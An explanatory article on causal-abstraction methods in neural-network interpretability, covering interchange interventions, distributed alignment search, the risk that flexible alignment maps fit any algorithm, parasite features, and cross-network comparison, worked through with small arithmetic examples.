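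### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose the task is to add three numbers, a, b and c. One algorithm computes S = a + b and then adds c. Two networks can each do the task with two linear hidden neurons and an output that adds their activations. The hidden neurons hold a + b and c in the left-first network, and a and b + c in the right-first network. Both networks output a + b + c for every input, so no behavioural test can distinguish them.

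An interchange intervention can. It uses two inputs, a base and a source:

1. Run the algorithm on the source and note the value of S.
2. Run the algorithm on the base, but replace S with the source's value.
3. Do the same in the network. Record the neuron that supposedly holds S while the network processes the source, then put that activation in place while it processes the base.
4. Compare the two outputs.

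For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 0, 5), the source's S is 4, so the algorithm should now give 4 + 3 = 7. The table shows this pair and two others:

| Base | Source | Algorithm | Left-first, neuron 1 swapped | Right-first, neuron 1 swapped | Right-first, neuron 2 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 0, 5) | 7 | 7 | 9 | 6 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (4, 2, 0) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 3 |
| (1, 2, 3) | (0, 3, 5) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 9 |

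Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of pairs for which the network's output equals the algorithm's. Here it is 100% for the left-first network, and 33% or 0% for the right-first network, depending on the neuron.

The result depends on which pairs are tested. The right-first network passes the second test only because the base and the source have the same b. If b were 2 in every test input, the network would score 100%. In the third pair, S is 3 for both inputs, so the swap should change nothing, and a neuron that doesn't affect the output would pass too. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore focuses on pairs where the intervention changes the output.

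An algorithm specifies the answer for each input, and also what the answer would be if S were different and c stayed the same. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) takes having a particular causal structure to mean that such statements about interventions are true of the network. Behaviour alone can't test these statements, because it includes only what the network does without intervention. For algorithms with several steps, *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines recursive interchange interventions, in which the swapped-in value can itself come from a run with an earlier swap.

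### Finding a variable that no single neuron holds

We knew which neuron to swap in the toy networks, but a trained network may spread a variable over many neurons. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out that earlier methods had to try candidate groups of neurons by brute force and assumed that each variable had its own group.

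Suppose we rotate the left-first network's hidden layer by 45 degrees and adjust the output weights to compensate. Its neurons now hold (S + c)/√2 and (c − S)/√2, and the output is √2 times the first neuron. The base (1, 2, 3) gives the activations (4.24, 0) and the source (4, 0, 5) gives (6.36, 0.71). Swapping S alone should produce 4 + 3 = 7, but swapping the first neuron produces 9 and swapping the second produces 6. If we first undo the rotation, the two vectors become (3, 3) and (4, 5). Swapping the first coordinate then gives (4, 3), and rotating back gives (4.95, −0.71), for which the network outputs 7.

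Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such a rotation automatically. If h_base and h_source are the activations of a layer on the two inputs, the new activations are

h_new = Q⁻¹[(I − D)Qh_base + DQh_source],

where Q is an orthogonal matrix and D is a diagonal matrix that keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the others to zero. Gradient descent adjusts Q until the network's outputs after the swap agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures IIA on pairs that played no part in fitting Q. Q is an alignment map, a function that translates activations into the variables of the algorithm. The original method requires the researcher to choose how many coordinates a variable gets, while an extension in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

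Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments on two tasks. One was hierarchical equality, in which the network receives two pairs of objects and must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches that within the second. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that no direct assignment of neurons to variables worked in the trained network, but rotating one layer was enough. The other task was lexical entailment, such as deciding whether being a dog implies being an animal. The part of the network that seemed to represent the entailment relation turned out to consist of smaller parts that represented the individual words. A perfect score for one variable can therefore hide finer structure that two networks may not share.

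DAS can't find S in the right-first network's hidden layer. The inputs (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2) both produce the hidden activations (1, 5), although S is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so no function of those activations can recover S. Most of the trouble with intervention tests comes from layers that discard very little information.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one small network

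If a network could match several incompatible algorithms, a match with one would be weak evidence that the network follows it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether this happens in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that the candidate explanations could be enumerated. Their main example computes XOR and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. Many algorithms can compute XOR. One computes "x or y" and "x and y", then checks that the first holds and the second doesn't. Another computes "x but not y" and "y but not x", then checks that either holds.

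They searched in two ways:

- Starting from the network, they listed every circuit, meaning every subset of its neurons and connections that links input to output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly without the rest of the network. For each circuit, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations. There were 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all.
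- Starting from two candidate algorithms, they searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate values. They found 159 placements with perfect IIA, after leaving out those that a broader placement already covered. Both algorithms passed.

More than one interpretation can fit a single neuron's activations equally well. Suppose a neuron's activation is x + y, where x and y are each 0 or 1. The neuron computes "x or y" if we count activations above 0.5 as true, and "x and y" if we count only those above 1.5 as true.

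As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect placement, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the reduction levelled off after four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

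Some of this variety is less alarming than it looks. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, which any network with duplicate neurons allows. XOR also has only four inputs, apart from the noise the researchers added, so there are only sixteen base–source pairs for telling algorithms apart. A task with more inputs has more pairs on which two algorithms could give different outputs. But Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

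Méloux and colleagues also discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If its purpose is to predict or control a network, several explanations can serve equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. If the purpose is to learn which algorithm the network uses, the existing criteria are too weak. Choosing the explanation with the fewest parts doesn't fix this, because one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out, and testing it against several criteria at once.

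Being able to predict and control two networks is not enough to compare them. If each network passes the intervention tests for both XOR algorithms, the results are equally consistent with the networks sharing an algorithm and with their using different ones. Passing also does not show which parts of the two networks correspond. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that agreement under interventions does not determine where a network represents each variable.

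### With an unrestricted map, any algorithm fits

DAS normally uses rotations, but the definition of causal abstraction on which it rests allows any reversible alignment map. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task, under these assumptions:

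1. The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts and digital images can.
2. Every layer gives different activations for different inputs, so it loses no information.
3. For every layer and every possible output, some activation vector produces that output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

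The second assumption lets a nonlinear map recode each input's activations as two parts, the value of the algorithm's variable and everything else. Swapping the first part between a base and a source creates a new combination, which the map must translate back into activations. If no real input produces that combination, the map can be defined to assign it any activations. Under the third assumption, some activations lead to exactly the output the algorithm requires, so the map can assign those, in effect storing the right answers for the network to output.

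The right-first network fails the second assumption, so no map works for it. Large networks may satisfy this assumption more easily. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random starting weights almost surely satisfy it, if we ignore rounding error.

They then tested whether gradient descent could find such maps in practice. On the hierarchical equality task, they compared three kinds of map in a small feedforward network: assigning whole neurons to variables, rotating the layer, and passing the activations through a reversible neural network. With rotations, the scores for the two algorithms that compute equality relations fell in the third layer, which might suggest that the variables are no longer there. With the reversible network, they were close to perfect in every layer. Even when the feedforward network had only random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA above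 80%.

The second task was indirect object identification. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Sutter and colleagues used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned all the models with the algorithm to some degree, and the alignment score for untrained models was 100%.

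These untrained models don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the map itself must have supplied the ability. By this standard, a trained model and a random one would "share an algorithm" for a task the random one can't do. Rotations gave more sensible results. In the 410-million-parameter model, their score rose during training roughly in step with the model's accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this makes them lean towards linear maps, but that they can't justify the preference formally. They call the problem the nonlinear representation dilemma: a linear map may miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, while with an unrestricted one, researchers find whatever they are looking for.

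The theorem shows that a map exists, not that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with names not used in fitting, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was low.

### Prediction as a test

Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as a new version of an argument in the philosophy of mind, made by Hilary Putnam and John Searle, that almost any physical system implements almost any computation if the rules of translation are loose enough. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the unrestricted definition as a minimal account of implementation, because even a contrived map lets someone control the network in the way the algorithm describes. But they deny that every implementation in this sense explains what the network does.

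Geiger, Harding and Icard think a good explanation should predict behaviour on inputs that nobody has tried. If a child solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces by comparing two relations, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. The variable "the second pair is the same" must then respond correctly to arrows. A map that only tabulates answers for shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that variables located with linear maps helped predict how a model would perform on new variants of a task.

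One practical argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read information that a linear map can extract. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that required a nonlinear map. But they cite small recurrent networks that stored sequences nonlinearly, and they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks.

### Linear maps can also find what isn't there

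Restricting the map to linear functions helps but does not remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) consider an absurd algorithm in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones. A competent language model instead writes "the woman next to the counter is", with a singular verb.

One of the network's layers might contain two coordinates. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and nothing later in the network uses it. The second controls the verb, and the model writes "is" when it is below zero and "are" when it is above. Because both subjects are singular, the second coordinate is −0.5 for each. If the alignment map places the supposed variable on the diagonal between the two coordinates, swapping the value along that diagonal from a "woman" sentence into a "man" sentence raises both coordinates by 1. The second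 becomes 0.5, so the model writes "are". The intervention succeeds, although gender never affects the verb when the model runs normally.

*Parasite Features* calls such a false variable a parasite feature. It links one direction that distinguishes inputs to another that steers outputs. The paper proves that invertible linear maps can create one whenever the inputs separate cleanly enough along the first direction, and that a similar result holds for rotations under stricter conditions. In a language model with a billion parameters, the researchers found the gender variable using a rotation followed by a linear map on just two coordinates. Rotations alone had some effect but did not align the variable consistently.

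A second case looks much more plausible. In two-digit addition, a person carries a one when the last digits add up to more than 9. Llama 3.1 8B adds such numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and a benchmark for interpretability methods already included the hypothesis that it uses a carry variable. With the slightly more flexible map, replacing this variable's value in 27 + 64 with its value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changed the answer from 91 to 81, the result the algorithm gives without the carry.

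Three further checks count against the carry variable. Removing the two dimensions that contained it reduced accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing random pairs of dimensions. This result is not conclusive alone, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts. The direction that separated sums with a carry from those without one was also perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer. Finally, the researchers could link the same carry information to changes in the answer other than 10, which no carrying algorithm predicts.

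Geometry alone can't always show whether an intervention is misleading. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues argued in 2024 that an intervention is misleading if it combines a direction that later layers ignore with one that steers the output. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine variable can lie at an angle to the ignored directions. In the rotated left-first network, for example, the output ignores the second neuron and S lies on a diagonal between the two neurons, yet the original network stored exactly S in one neuron. When only S changes in the input, the activations move along that diagonal. In the gender example, when only gender changes, the activations move along the unread coordinate and the verb coordinate doesn't change. The swap for S therefore reproduces a change that inputs cause naturally, but the swap for gender does not.

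Swaps may also push a network into states it never normally reaches, and stitching layers can do the same when they have too much freedom. *Parasite Features* credits earlier work by Grant and colleagues with distinguishing harmless departures, which affect only directions the network ignores, from harmful ones, which activate unfamiliar behaviour.

### Swapping activations between networks

All the methods so far compare a network with an algorithm. If we want to compare two networks, we can also take the source from one network and the base from the other. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, gives each network its own rotation, so that the variable occupies the same coordinates in both. To move a value from network A into network B, the method computes

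h_new = Q_B⁻¹[(I − D)Q_B h_B + DQ_A h_A],

where h_A and h_B are the networks' activations on the source and the base. If the layers differ in width, the method pads or shortens the transferred part.

For the left-first network and its rotated copy, Q_A does nothing and Q_B undoes the rotation. The source gives (4, 5) in the left-first network. The base gives (4.24, 0) in the copy, which Q_B turns into (3, 3). Copying S from the source to the base gives (4, 3), and the copy outputs 7, as it should.

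Training adjusts both rotations together, using swaps between the networks in both directions and swaps within each network. The within-network swaps encourage the rotations to separate information that affects behaviour from the rest. Grant reports the IIA of the worst direction, so a good result in one direction can't hide a failure in the other. Comparing n networks takes n rotations, whereas stitching every ordered pair takes n(n − 1) layers. If the swap covers every coordinate, the two rotations combine into an ordinary stitching layer, so the method is a stricter test than stitching only when the swap leaves part of the base's activations in place.

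Grant tested this on counting. A network reads up to 20 items and a signal, then must produce one response per item. Two recurrent networks (GRUs) trained from different random seeds could exchange the information that controlled their answers through as few as four dimensions. Stitching worked almost perfectly with only two dimensions. According to Grant, this is because a stitching layer replaces the whole activation vector and so, as with class clusters, needs only one adequate vector for each answer.

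Transferring hidden states between GRUs and transformers worked poorly, although both solved more than 99.99% of the problems. Earlier work by Grant and colleagues suggests this is because the GRU keeps a running count in its hidden state, while the transformer recalculates the count at each step from the items it can attend to. Replacing one hidden state therefore changes the GRU's count but not the count the transformer calculates at the next step. On two similarity measures, including CKA, the GRU and transformer hidden states scored higher than Grant considered plausible.

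The method can also target a single variable. Grant trained other GRUs to respond with the count rounded to a multiple of three, or with its remainder after division by four. DAS could find a count in each network separately, but the counts transferred less well between networks trained on different tasks. So two networks may both contain a count by the usual test but store it in forms that a scaled rotation can't map onto each other.

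Grant also fine-tuned versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to be toxic or non-toxic. Toxic versions aligned better with each other than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic versions aligned no better with each other than with toxic ones. The result therefore does not yet provide a reliable way to recognise a toxic model.

A successful transfer shows that two networks store interchangeable values at the chosen points, but not that they computed those values in the same way. A network that looked up a + b in a stored table could exchange S with the left-first network as well as that network's rotated copy does. Grant also acknowledges that the method is not guaranteed to remove irrelevant activity, so a false variable of the kind described in *Parasite Features* remains possible.

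### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sun and Toneva do not need to write down an algorithm or a variable. They define an interpretation as an algorithm described at a chosen level of detail, and its implementations as all the networks it correctly describes. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva sample some. For each network, they identify the parts that don't affect its performance on the task, then alter or remove those parts to make a variant that should have the same interpretation. Their procedure, Congruity, checks whether each network's representations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network. Two representations are close if a linear map predicts each one well from the other.

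If the two networks have different interpretations, each should nearly always be closer to its own variant. If they share an interpretation, the other network should be closer about half the time. The score is 1 when the comparisons split evenly and 0 when they all favour the same side. If 30 of 40 comparisons favour a network's own variant, the score is 0.5.

They calibrated the score on the hand-written solutions for detecting a permutation of the numbers 1 to 10. Variants of the same solution scored high. Pairs of different sorting solutions averaged 0.43, while pairs of a sorting and a counting solution averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflected the difference in procedure, which accuracy had not. The 0.43 average is also consistent with the four sorting solutions sharing a broad strategy but differing in detail.

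Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to about 2.8 billion parameters on indirect object identification. Other researchers had analysed the internals of these models and found that the two families use different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. Congruity did not simply group models by size. There were a few unexplained exceptions, such as a raised score between a smaller Pythia model and GPT-2 medium.

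They also compared how GPT-2 predicts the next token with how it identifies a word's part of speech. The score was 0.48 across all tokens and higher for full stops and closing brackets, which depend more on grammar. But 0.48 is above the average score for two different sorting solutions, so scores from different tasks don't share a common scale, and each task needs its own calibration.

Two theorems connect similar representations with equivalent interpretations. Let d_int measure how far apart the two sets of implementations are, and let d_rep be the error in predicting the networks' representations from each other. Leaving out the exact error terms, the theorems state that

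(d_rep − errors)/(L + 1) ≤ d_int ≤ d_rep + κ₁ + κ₂ + errors.

L measures how strongly a small change in a network's parts can alter its representations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much the implementations of each interpretation differ from one another. The error terms grow if the networks' outputs differ or if their representations have little linear relation to the outputs.

The left side means that very different representations rule out closely equivalent interpretations if L is small. The right side means that similar representations imply similar interpretations only if each interpretation is specific. The interpretation "it turns these inputs into these outputs" fits every network with the same behaviour, so κ is very large and the upper bound is useless.

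Researchers can measure congruity without stating the algorithm, but they must first find out which parts of each network matter. The measure may also miss true matches. A variant made by editing a network keeps most of its weights, so it may stay closer to the original than an independently trained network does, even when that network follows the same algorithm. A high score is therefore easier to interpret than a low one.

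### When an alignment claim carries weight

An alignment claim is strongest if the researcher chooses the kind of map before looking at the scores and uses the same kind for both networks. Rotating one layer and using a few coordinates per variable makes a false match much less likely than a deep reversible network used as the map. If a more flexible map is necessary, reporting how the score changes with flexibility lets readers judge how much the map contributes to it.

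The test should use interventions that played no part in fitting the map. New pairings of familiar inputs are a weak test, because the map may have memorised the inputs. Sutter and colleagues' maps failed only when the inputs contained new names. A comparison of two networks should run the same unfamiliar inputs through both.

Untrained networks of the same architecture provide a baseline. Sutter and colleagues note that earlier intervention studies sometimes found above-chance scores in random models, even with simpler maps than theirs. They also found that a linear map's IIA could exceed the network's own accuracy, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task. A large gap between trained and untrained networks makes that explanation less likely.

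Rival algorithms need to be tested with the same search and the same number of coordinates. The most useful base–source pairs are ones where the rivals predict different outputs. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 0, 5), replacing a + b should give 4 + 3 = 7, while replacing b + c should give 1 + 5 = 6. The links between carrying and changes other than 10 showed that it is also useful to test a nonsensical rival, because the method is too permissive if that rival passes.

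Finally, the claim holds only for a stated set of inputs. The right-first network passes perfectly for S if b is fixed, but fails if b varies. If two networks pass on one sentence pattern with common names, the result supports a shared algorithm for sentences of that kind. Any wider claim requires interventions on a wider range of text.
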